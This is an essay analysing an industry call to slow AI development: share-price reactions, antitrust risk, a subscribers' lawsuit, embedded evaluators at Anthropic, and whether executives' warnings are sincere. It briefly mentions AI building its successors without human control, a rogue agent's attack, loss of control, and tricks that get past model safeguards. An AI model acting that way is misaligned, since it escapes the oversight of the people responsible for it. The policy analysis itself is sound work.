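AI shares fell around the world on Monday 14 September, two days after the essay appeared (Choe, 2026, *AI stocks drop, but the rest of Wall Street holds steadier*). The table combines Choe's closing figures with those from Asianet Newsable and Exame.

| Share or index | What it represents | Change on the day |
|---|---|---|
| SoftBank | A large investor in OpenAI | −10.7% |
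| Intel and Micron | Chips | More than −5% each |
| Broadcom | Chips | −4.8% |
| AMD | Chips | −4.4% |
| Nvidia | Chips | −3.4% |
| SpaceX | Rockets, satellites and AI | −2% |
| S&P 500 | Large American companies | −0.5% |
| ServiceNow | Business software | +7.4% |
| Palo Alto Networks | Cybersecurity | +13% |
| CrowdStrike | Cybersecurity | About +15% |

Shares in companies that supply power to data centres also fell. GE Vernova was down 8% at 10 a.m. in New York, according to ETV Bharat's *AI Stocks Drop On Calls For A Global Slowdown* (2026). But shares in some of the biggest chip buyers, including Alphabet and Microsoft, rose that morning. In Roytburg's *Wall Street’s AI doomsday trade is here* (2026), Gil Luria, an analyst at the investment firm D.A. Davidson, said this was because, if progress slowed, these buyers could stop building data centres and collect the returns on those they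 already had, whereas Nvidia would lose orders.

Investors had other bad news that day. Oil had risen above $108 a barrel, the interest rate on ten-year US government debt had touched 5%, and traders expected the Federal Reserve to raise rates. SoftBank had an additional problem, because Altman had just said that OpenAI would probably not list its shares until the following year. But expensive oil and high interest rates don't explain why software companies gained while chipmakers lost, or why more shares in the S&P 500 rose than fell. The obvious explanation is that investors were buying and selling shares based on how a slowdown would affect each company's profits. Several software companies' shares had dropped sharply that year on fears that AI-powered competitors would take their business, and slower progress would delay that threat.

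Prices alone don't show how likely investors thought a slowdown was, because they also depend on how much damage investors expected it to do. If investors believed that an actual slowdown would take a third off Nvidia's value, a 3.4% fall would correspond to a rise of about 10 percentage points in the probability of a slowdown (3.4 / 33.3). If they thought it would take off only 10%, the same fall would correspond to a rise of 34 points.

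The prices are even worse evidence about catastrophe. CrowdStrike's rise suggests that investors expected companies to spend more on cybersecurity, which companies might do after reading a frightening essay even if it were wrong. Traders also have little reason to price in human extinction, since it would wipe out every investment.

Some analysts doubted from the start that much would change. Bank of America told clients to ignore the "noise" and expected the industry to regulate itself without cutting its spending much. Luria noted that no developer had announced a moratorium on training, and said that until they did, they were "not actually slowing down."

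The market soon recovered. On 21 September the technology-heavy Nasdaq index rose 2.3% and closed at a record high for the first time since early June, according to Deutsche Wirtschafts-Nachrichten's *US-Marktbericht* (2026). Like the fall, the rebound had several causes. Oil prices had fallen for four days in a row, and American and Chinese officials had spoken warmly of their talks on AI and trade. But investors would hardly have bid Intel up 11% in a day if they had still expected a slowdown deep enough to hurt chipmakers.

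### Why rivals may not agree to slow down

Any developer can legally slow down alone, but developers that agree to slow down together may break US antitrust law. Section 1 of the Sherman Act bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Under the per se rule, courts treat some agreements between competitors, such as those to fix prices or to restrict output for its own sake, as illegal whatever the justification. If the restriction is part of a legitimate joint project, courts use the "rule of reason" and weigh its benefits for competition against its harms.

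In the classic case of restricting output, bakeries agree to bake less bread, the price rises, and customers get nothing in return. Developers who agreed to improve their models more slowly would also give customers less than competition would. They would reply that customers and everybody else get a safer product. But the Supreme Court rejected a similar argument in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The society had forbidden engineers to compete on price because, it said, cheap engineering endangers the public, and the court refused to accept that competition itself was the danger.

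The antitrust risk of an agreement therefore depends heavily on its form. Holland & Knight thinks a court would treat a collective promise to slow down very differently from joint investment in safety research that leaves each company to set its own timetable. An existing law on joint research offers only partial protection. In 2014 the two federal antitrust agencies, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), said companies could generally share technical information about cyberattacks. By the same reasoning, Anthropic could probably warn Google about a trick that gets past a model's safeguards, but agreeing with Google on when to release the next model would be much riskier.

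Amodei wrote that the government would need to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", as quoted in CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*. Two days later, Altman said that OpenAI saw no need to wait for an antitrust exemption or new legislation before starting work. Lehane then disclosed that OpenAI had been working on safety with Anthropic and Google for several weeks, and he didn't think the three companies needed a waiver to talk about it. Amodei and Lehane may both be right about the law, because it mostly allows companies to discuss safety but mostly prohibits them from jointly limiting progress.

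Officials were skeptical of the idea. Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for both regulation and an antitrust exemption. He was giving his personal opinion and didn't name Anthropic. Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC before him, argued that existing law could already deal with dangerous products. Stanley Woodward, the head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, was more receptive and offered a meeting to any developer with a specific concern. His department was considering new guidance in September, according to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*. By October AI companies had asked Congress and federal regulators for an exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown (Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*), which is much broader than the narrow waiver in Amodei's essay.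 Some lawmakers and smaller technology companies worried that even limited protection would strengthen the biggest developers, according to PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver*.

### The subscribers' lawsuit

On 18 September four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI in a federal court in California. They accuse the companies of agreeing to slow the improvement of competing products, which would make subscriptions worth less. They want to represent all paying subscribers in the country and are asking for three times their losses and a court order against the agreement.

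*Buist v. Anthropic PBC* relies almost entirely on what executives said in public. Stan (2026) explains in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that the plaintiffs have no leaked emails, confidential witnesses or meeting minutes. The plaintiffs claim that the companies agreed "in public", with Amodei's essay as the offer and his rivals' replies as acceptance. They also argue that Amodei asked for a waiver because he knew that coordination might be illegal, and that OpenAI went ahead anyway.

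According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*, the plaintiffs accept that AI development needs to slow down but call Amodei's plan a "shortcut" that replaces each company's own accountability with collective restraint. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, said that AI "could kill us all" if private agreements between powerful companies control its safety.

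The plaintiffs will probably find it hardest to prove that there was an agreement. "Dario is right" is an opinion, and Musk followed it by saying that research probably wouldn't slow. Competitors may share an opinion and even act alike without having agreed to anything. Subscribers would also have to show that they lost something, which is hard if models kept improving quickly. The weeks of private work that Lehane disclosed may help the plaintiffs more, depending on what the companies discussed. No court appears to have ruled on the complaint by early December.

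Even a weak case can discourage cooperation, because a company's lawyers now have a concrete reason to stop its executives from discussing release dates with competitors. It also gives a respectable excuse to developers that don't want to slow down.

### What the Chamber of Commerce's experts advised

The US Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business association, asked a group of antitrust experts whether developers should get special treatment if they agree that safety requires a slower rollout. The Chamber published their anonymous replies in *AI & Antitrust* (2026) without saying how many there were or taking a position on the slowdown.

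Most of the experts opposed a formal exemption and thought guidance from the antitrust agencies would be useful. Several suggested a business review letter, in which the Justice Department tells a company whether it intends to challenge a plan the company has described. One recalled a long history of industries using safety to justify standards that hurt competition. The Chamber's website also carries the opinion of an expert who opposed an exemption but thought major developers had already shown they lacked the incentive to make AI safe, and concluded that the government should regulate AI in advance.

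One expert returned to the engineers' case of 1978 to argue that if antitrust officials may excuse a loss of competition because it makes people safer, they will soon have to consider every other social goal that somebody thinks is worth a little less competition. The expert preferred guidance to an act of Congress because agencies can withdraw guidance when the technology changes.

Guidance describes what the agencies intend to do, but it doesn't stop private plaintiffs from suing. Judges may find it persuasive, but they don't have to follow it. A favorable letter from the Justice Department would therefore not have prevented *Buist v. Anthropic PBC*. An exemption passed by Congress could have, and so could a law ordering every developer to slow down, because the companies would then be following a government order rather than an agreement with each other. Such a law looks better than an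 exemption on most counts. It would bind Meta and Nvidia's other customers as well as the volunteers, and elected officials would set the limits, though Congress would have to pass it.

### What had happened by December

Anthropic made the most progress on outside evaluators. On 15 October it announced that six employees of METR, a non-profit that tests advanced models, had company laptops, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment staff. They are not allowed to see customer data, legally privileged documents or the details of how Anthropic designs its models. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, although it can remove narrowly defined information. METR can publicly dispute these removals without revealing what was removed.

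Other evaluators get less access than METR. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological threats, is reviewing one chapter of an Anthropic risk report and needs the company's permission to publish. Anthropic also plans a middle level of access for evaluators who may publish without approval but see less than METR does. OpenAI had promised embedded evaluators but did not yet have them in place in mid-October, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*.

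Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had first sought significant control in negotiations over what evaluators could publish, because they feared leaks of trade secrets. The fear is understandable, since evaluators often need to know how a company trains a model to judge how dangerous the model is, and that information is valuable to competitors.

Critics also question the evaluators' independence. Anthropic and OpenAI choose who inspects them, much as companies choose their own auditors. The American Conservative points out that METR has received money from Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder Holden Karnofsky now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. It adds that Anthropic is paying another evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture, $1 billion over five years. None of this shows that anyone has softened a finding. A government could remove the doubt by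 appointing the evaluators itself, as it does with bank supervisors.

Coordination among developers has made less progress. In September, President Trump called the idea of AI destroying humanity a "HOAX" and worried about losing ground to China, but at the end of the month he signed the voluntary safety accord with six companies. IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord* quotes the signatories' declaration that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely". That is closer to Zuckerberg's position than to Amodei's, which helps to explain how both of them could sign. The accord does not limit the speed of development. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, it also does not specify who the auditors will be or how they should test a model.

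Nadella, Jeff Bezos of Amazon and Lisa Su of AMD attended the White House meeting but did not sign the accord, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. They may have objected to the text, or nobody may have asked them to sign. Amazon and Microsoft supply much of the computing power that frontier developers use, so any serious attempt to limit training would eventually need their help.

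The one practical result of international cooperation was that the White House took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. Amodei praised this in a second essay that November. A hotline could keep a rogue agent's attack from being mistaken for an act of war, but it would not slow AI development.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) went beyond voluntary promises and proposed a law. Under his proposal, Congress would require risk assessments, testing and audits, and embedded evaluators. It would also set speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that builds its successors without people in control, and would control the pace of frontier development more generally. He described Anthropic's own recent measures as first steps towards following these rules voluntarily, which the company hoped to formalise over time. He still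 thought that stopping or pausing AI development was neither feasible nor desirable, but said Anthropic would stop if it ever concluded that nobody could build AI safely. Congress had passed no such law by early December.

It is harder to tell whether any developer has slowed down than whether it has let in evaluators. A company could let outsiders check by publishing a limit on its training runs or on its use of AI in research, or by naming a model it held back and saying for how long. Without such disclosures, the outsiders best placed to tell are probably the six METR employees at Anthropic, who can see how the company trains its models and may publish what they find about its practices.

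## Why executives' warnings and their companies' conduct differ

Anthropic released a new leading model, Claude Opus 5.5, ten days after Amodei asked the industry to slow down. People usually explain contrasts like this in one of four ways. Executives may issue warnings because danger makes their product sound powerful. They may be sincere but run companies that would bear little of the harm. They may fear losing to rivals if they slow down alone. Or they may not expect a catastrophe, or have a different danger in mind. More than one explanation can be true of the same company, but they call for different remedies. For example, a law that binds every developer would do a lot to ease the fear of losing to rivals, but it wouldn't change the mind of an executive who thinks the danger is imaginary.

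### Danger as a selling point

Fortune published a careful version of the marketing argument in October 2026. Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, reasons roughly as follows:

1. Developers need enormous sums from investors, so they have to present AI as one of the most powerful technologies in history.
2. Nothing sounds more powerful than a technology that could kill everyone.
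3. A warning of extinction therefore helps to sell AI, whether or not the speaker intends it to.

Serazio, who teaches communication at Boston College, accepts that the risks may be real and thinks a warning can be both alarming and an advertisement. This is a milder claim than the accusation people often draw from it, that executives don't mean what they say. To support that accusation, a critic would also have to show that executives would keep quiet if the warnings didn't help sales.

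The history of the warnings counts against that premise. Altman wrote his 2015 essay before OpenAI was founded, and Amodei was working on AI's risks by 2016, years before he co-founded Anthropic. These dates are evidence of sincerity, but they do not refute Serazio's own argument, because a belief someone formed honestly in 2016 can still be useful to a company raising money in 2026.

Share prices are weak evidence of how investors judge these warnings. AI shares fell after Amodei's September essay, but investors were probably reacting to the prospect of a slowdown rather than to the danger. Anthropic's own shares weren't trading then, but they were by 30 November, when Amodei published his second essay and announced a delay in training the next model. They rose 15.9% that day, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. On its own, the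 rise would be good evidence for the marketing argument. But *Same Song, New Ticker*, a Tech Trenches blog post very hostile to Anthropic, points out that the index company MSCI was adding the stock to its global indexes at that day's close, which forced index funds to buy it.

The same post lists Anthropic's warnings beside its product launches and fundraising, and argues that every warning this year came close to one or the other. Anthropic launches products and raises money so often that almost any date would fit the pattern. Between the two essays, which appeared on 12 September and 30 November, the company released models on 22 September and 9 November, published its S-1 on 26 October and listed its shares on 19 November, 11 days before the second essay. Of the 80 days from one essay to the other, 69 fell within 11 days of one of those four events, so a warning on a random day would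 have had an 86% chance of coming that close to one.

Anthropic's S-1 prospectus is harder to reconcile with the marketing argument. Mowshowitz found that it played down the danger, but if danger sells shares, a company should stress it most to people deciding whether to buy them. Lawyers may have insisted on the drier wording, but that would mean legal caution outweighed any sales value the warnings had. Serazio himself notes that AI is already deeply unpopular, so warnings may also put customers off.

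### When most of the harm falls on outsiders

An executive who fully believes a warning may still run a company that spends too little on safety. This can happen if managers pay for a precaution only when it saves the company more than it costs, because a company can't lose more than everything it has and a catastrophe would mostly hurt people with no stake in the company.

Suppose a developer worth $1 trillion faces a 1% chance of causing $100 trillion of damage. The most it can lose is its whole value, so its expected loss is at most 1% of $1 trillion, or $10 billion. Society's expected loss is 1% of $100 trillion, or $1 trillion. Suppose also that a $50 billion safety programme would halve the chance of disaster. It would save society $500 billion in expected damage, ten times its price. But it would save the company at most $5 billion, so the company would turn it down, even if everyone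 on the board agreed that the risk was 1%.

This explains the warnings as well as the conduct. An executive who understands the arithmetic and answers to shareholders might tell the public that the danger is serious and ask for a law, while the company carries on much as before. Damages are limited in the same way. Amodei wants regulation in addition to liability, and Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees that liability is vital but not enough on its own.

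One reply, familiar from McRitchie's lawsuit against Meta's directors, is that many investors own the whole market. If $30 trillion of the $100 trillion in damage fell on other listed companies, investors with an equal share of every company would together expect to lose $300 billion on those holdings, 30 times the developer's own expected loss. For them the safety programme would be a bargain, saving their portfolios about $155 billion. They would still ignore the $70 trillion of damage to everybody else, but their interests would be much closer to society's than the developer's are.

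But these investors rarely decide anything. McRitchie lost his case, and Anthropic's co-founders, whose wealth is mostly in that one company, can outvote its other shareholders on most matters.

Executives and their families would also die if humanity went extinct, a personal loss that the company's accounts don't include. The explanation that companies take risks because the harm falls on others is therefore weaker for extinction than for a cyberattack that costs strangers hundreds of billions of dollars. It still partly applies, because an executive who would give up a great deal to avoid a 1% chance of dying is weighing only a few of the eight billion lives at risk.

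### Two companies in a race

According to the competition argument, developers would all prefer everyone to go more slowly, but each gains by going faster whatever the others do, and none can hold the others to a promise. The table below uses numbers from *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025), which is about rival states rather than companies. Higher numbers are better for the company, and only their order matters.

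| | B slows down | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A slows down | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
| A races | A gets 4, B gets 0 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

Executives could sincerely call for a slowdown and still race if their companies are in a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two companies, A and B, each choose whether to race or slow down. If B slows down, A gets a payoff of 4 by racing and 3 by slowing down. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and nothing by slowing down. Racing is better for A either way, and the same is true for B, so both race and get 2, although both would get 3 if they both slowed down.

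Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is the clearest case of a developer giving this reason in writing. Under earlier versions, Anthropic promised to reduce its own models' risks to acceptable levels whatever its rivals did. It rewrote the policy in February 2026, citing a "collective action problem": if one careful developer paused and the others didn't, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. Anthropic admits that this situation has not yet arisen. The policy now lists what Anthropic will do alone separately from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and Anthropic won't commit to the second list by itself.

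The payoff table fits only some circumstances. In one kind of race, both players would rather race than be careful together. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) uses such a game: two reckless players get 2 points each per round, while two careful players get only 1 each. It calls this a "Deadlock" game because, apart from the danger, the players wouldn't gain from joint restraint. But once the maximum risk of losing everything through recklessness passes about 13%, careful players come out ahead over the whole race. A company that puts the risk well below such a threshold doesn't want a slowdown and has no dilemma.

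The table also no longer applies when the danger is high enough. Suppose that if either company races, there is some probability *p* of a disaster that leaves both with nothing. Racing alone is then worth 4 × (1 − *p*). Once *p* exceeds 25%, that is less than the 3 each company gets when both slow down, so neither would want to break a mutual slowdown. But a company that expected its rival to race would still race, since slowing down alone is worth nothing. Mutual slowdown and mutual racing are then both stable, and which one occurs depends on whether the companies trust each other to slow down.

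Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, reach a similar result in a more realistic model. Two firms continually adjust their speed while safety research advances at a fixed rate. When the leading firm's technology gets ahead of safety research, a disaster that would end both firms' profits becomes possible. At low levels of risk, both firms race. At moderate levels, they may either race or pace themselves, depending on what each expects of the other. At high levels, they always pace themselves, and the leader stops until safety research or its rival catches up. The firms in the model care only about their own profits, and they would pace themselves more readily if they also counted the harm to society.

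If the model is even roughly right, executives who believe the risk is very high have a selfish reason to slow down together. Their continued racing suggests that they think the risk is lower than that, or that each expects the others to race. Secrecy makes racing more likely, because a firm that can hide its progress can build a bigger lead before its rival responds. Outside evaluators with access to unreleased AI systems would therefore make restraint easier as well as verify it. However, the model has only two firms, and real developers also have to consider Meta, xAI and several Chinese companies.

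Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum object to the payoff table more fundamentally. They think the winner of a reckless race would still face much of the danger, and that racing makes a rival more likely to race, so a player shouldn't treat the rival's choice as fixed. Developers have also shown that they can wait. According to Tech Trenches, Amodei wrote in October that Anthropic had held Mythos back from February to June and probably given up a good part of a lead of several months. OpenAI halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra on 28 September because its own researchers had safety concerns (KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*). Competition evidently limits how long a developer will wait, but fear of being overtaken is a poor reason to refuse a one-month delay.

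### Doubt, or a different danger

Some of the gap between words and conduct comes from comparing one group's words with another group's conduct. The executives who talk about extinction mostly run AI developers, while the companies whose conduct looks narrow mostly use AI rather than develop it. Most chief executives in the 2023 Yale poll ruled out AI destroying humanity, and few corporate leaders in Just Capital's first survey put loss of control near the top of their safety concerns. If a bank's chief executive warns about hackers and the bank spends heavily on security, its conduct matches the warning.

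Some heads of technology companies don't share Amodei's fears. Nvidia's Jensen Huang is one of them, and his company's conduct is consistent with his views.

However, doubt about the danger is a poor explanation for the executives who have warned most loudly, since Altman, Amodei and Hassabis all signed a statement about the risk of extinction from AI. More likely, they think the danger is real and that they can manage it. In his second essay, Amodei argues that the odds of disaster aren't fixed and that the right choices can make the risks very small. He also believes that Anthropic makes other developers safer by setting an example, which he calls a "race to the top". He asks recruits who chose Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down, and he finds that those companies then take more interest in it. Someone with these beliefs has good reason both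 to warn people about AI and to build it.

This belief is also very convenient for the head of an AI company. Mowshowitz complains that Amodei asserts it more than he argues for it. Amodei has promised to stop if he concludes that nobody can build AI safely, but Mowshowitz sees no explanation of why Amodei would notice in time. Amodei himself concedes that the example works best when set from the front of the race, but that being in front speeds everybody up.

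### What it would cost to pretend

Outsiders can't observe executives' beliefs directly, but they can ask what an insincere person would have done. The economist Michael Spence formalised this idea in 1973, using education as his example. Employers can't see how able an applicant is, but if studying is harder for less able people, a degree is evidence of ability even if the course taught nothing useful. CSET's work on costly signals applies the same reasoning to AI. A statement or an act is better evidence of belief when it requires a sacrifice that someone without the belief would not make.

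Suppose an observer thinks an executive is equally likely to be sincere or insincere. If 90% of sincere executives and 80% of insincere ones would sign a one-sentence statement, a signature raises the probability of sincerity only from 50% to 53% (0.9 / 1.7). If 60% of sincere executives but only 10% of insincere ones would delay a profitable product, a delay raises it from 50% to 86% (0.6 / 0.7). A delay costs both kinds of executive the same revenue, but only the sincere ones value the safer product they get in return.

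A promise that a company can rewrite is a weak signal by this standard, even if rewriting it may be sensible policy. In 2023 Anthropic promised to define the fourth level of its safety scale before it built models that reached the third. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported in May 2025 that the company had released Claude 4 Opus with third-level protections without having fully defined the fourth level. Anthropic replied that a 2024 revision had replaced the old commitment, and that its current policy specified which abilities would call for the fourth level.

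The release of Opus 5.5 on 22 September, ten days after Amodei's essay, is weaker evidence of insincerity than the timing suggests. Anthropic must have trained most of the model before the essay, and Amodei had asked for enough time and outside checks, not for an end to releases. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) states that outside evaluators, including METR, tested the model before its release, and that it did better than any earlier model on the company's main test of behaviour. It also matched Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic already had, on most work. Anthropic still promoted Opus 5.5 as a competitive advance, calling it "the new leading model" and advertising running costs 40% below those of Opus 5.

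Anthropic would probably have released Opus 5.5 whether or not its warnings were sincere, so the release is weak evidence either way. Withholding the model would have been much stronger evidence of sincerity, because the company needed it. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic had fallen behind OpenAI in practical quality before Opus 5.5 restored its lead. He puts Anthropic's third-quarter revenue at $16.8 billion, or about $180 million a day. At that rate, losing just 5% of revenue during a six-week delay would have cost the company about $380 million.

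On 17 September Anthropic disclosed that about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research in a sample week in July went to safety work. For research done by AI itself, the share was about 12% (Soni, *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*). Both percentages exclude the computing that serves customers. Anthropic considers them conservative because, when work helped safety and capability equally, it counted that work as capability work. It also cautions that some safety research depends more on people than on computers (Business Today, *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*).

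Anthropic's 6% looks small for a company whose chief executive puts the chance of destroying humanity at 10% or more, but there is no agreed figure to compare it with. OpenAI once promised 20% of the computing power it had secured to a team working on controlling superintelligence. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite reports that it broke the promise, and it disbanded the team in 2024. Anthropic published an unflattering number when no law required it to, which an insincere company would have been less likely to do. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* also says the company would expect its figures to shift if developers coordinated on pacing. That follows from the competition argument, but a company that wanted to postpone the expense would write the same thing.

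A bigger safety share wouldn't necessarily mean slower progress either. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a developer that divides its computing power among capability research, safety research and customers. If the developer takes the extra computing power for safety from customers, new capabilities arrive on the same dates as before. If it takes it from capability research, they arrive later, which gives safety researchers more time. Taking it from customers still helps a great deal in the model, cutting the chance of catastrophe from 25% to 14% in one case, though such figures depend heavily on the assumed productivity of safety research. To judge the effect of a larger safety share, an observer therefore needs to know which other use of computing power was reduced.

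**Evaluator access.** Giving METR's staff access was a stronger signal than publishing a percentage, because Anthropic can't veto their findings. METR might have published something damaging weeks before Anthropic sold its shares. On 5 November, METR reported that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, probably mostly because AI was helping to build them. This is alarming to anyone who worries about runaway progress, but an investor might read it as good news. Tech Trenches adds that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR considered most informative. Mowshowitz thinks that developers, including well-meaning ones, have given evaluators less than the employee-like access they promised because they have trade secrets to protect. The signal would be much stronger if METR published a finding that made Anthropic drop a release and the company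 continued to give METR's staff access.

### The delay announced in November

The delay that Amodei announced in his second essay may be the biggest sacrifice Anthropic has made so far to back up its warnings. The company pushed back the start of pretraining, the first and longest stage of building a model, by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. He called six weeks substantial because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic had a three-month lead, six weeks would use up half of it.

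The company also moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and began moving more than 100 others, including senior technical leaders (Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*). The 100 are about 2% of roughly 5,300 employees, but probably a much larger share of the people who build models. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to help develop more capable ones, and it has paused the general release of new advanced models. In Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, Amodei says holding models back has led to "costly delays".

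Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the day training begins. Anthropic had already told investors in October, in its S-1, about a delay of more than a month, so the essay presented an old decision as news. But the earlier disclosure also makes the delay more believable, since a company can be sued over a false statement in a prospectus, and Tech Trenches accepts that Anthropic probably did move something. How much Anthropic gave up is less clear, because smaller-scale research has continued and will make up part of the lost time, as Amodei acknowledges in a note that UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) cites. And if investors reward such announcements, an insincere company would also have reason to make them.

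### Evidence that would separate the explanations

Private documents would be the best test of the argument that executives' warnings are marketing. If executives express the same fears in internal emails not meant for customers or investors, they aren't inventing those fears to sell shares. The subscribers' antitrust lawsuit could bring some of those emails into court if it proceeds far enough. Researchers could also check whether executives keep warning once it hurts sales, since those who warn only to sell would stop.

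If the external-harm explanation is right, companies will spend most on precautions that also protect themselves. A developer would spend more on preventing theft of its models, which would expose its trade secrets, than on preventing rare misuse that harms strangers. Much of Anthropic's November programme fits this pattern, including restricted computing clusters and fixes for more than 18,000 internal security problems, although stolen models would also endanger the public. The evidence would be stronger if safety spending jumped after a new law made developers insure against harm to outsiders, without anyone changing their opinion of the danger.

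Anthropic's own policy provides a test of whether competition is what keeps it from slowing down. The policy commits the company to delay development as needed if it has clear evidence of a significant lead, or if all its close competitors can show that they have strong safety measures and it can't yet match them. If Anthropic carries on as before in either situation, competition was not what had been stopping it. A company that fails to slow down only because it fears its rivals should also want a strict law that binds them all. Tech Trenches recounts that a draft bill Anthropic circulated in Congress before October would have let only the Commerce Department ask a judge to halt a model, and only over an imminent risk of more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage. Amodei's November proposals go much further. The draft is hard to reconcile with the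 claim that only competition keeps Anthropic from slowing down, though it may have reflected what the company thought Congress would pass.

To find out what executives really expect, a pollster could ask them anonymously how likely a specific catastrophe is by a given date and how much their company spends to prevent it. No survey of executives since 2023 has published answers to both questions.

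Audited records of computing power would help with almost all of this. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that developers log every job their chips run and publish the share of computing power that goes to capability research. In their illustration, that share falls from 66% without pacing to 20% with it, while 51% goes to serving customers. They admit that a determined company could cheat the basic version, and estimate that extra checks could limit the error to about 6%. That would be precise enough to detect a drop as large as the one in their illustration, but not to reliably measure a safety share of only 6%.

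A smaller check could come sooner. Amodei has said Anthropic will extend its delay if it isn't satisfied with its safety progress by January. If METR's staff are still inside the company then, they could publish the date training begins and say whether the safety work was finished.
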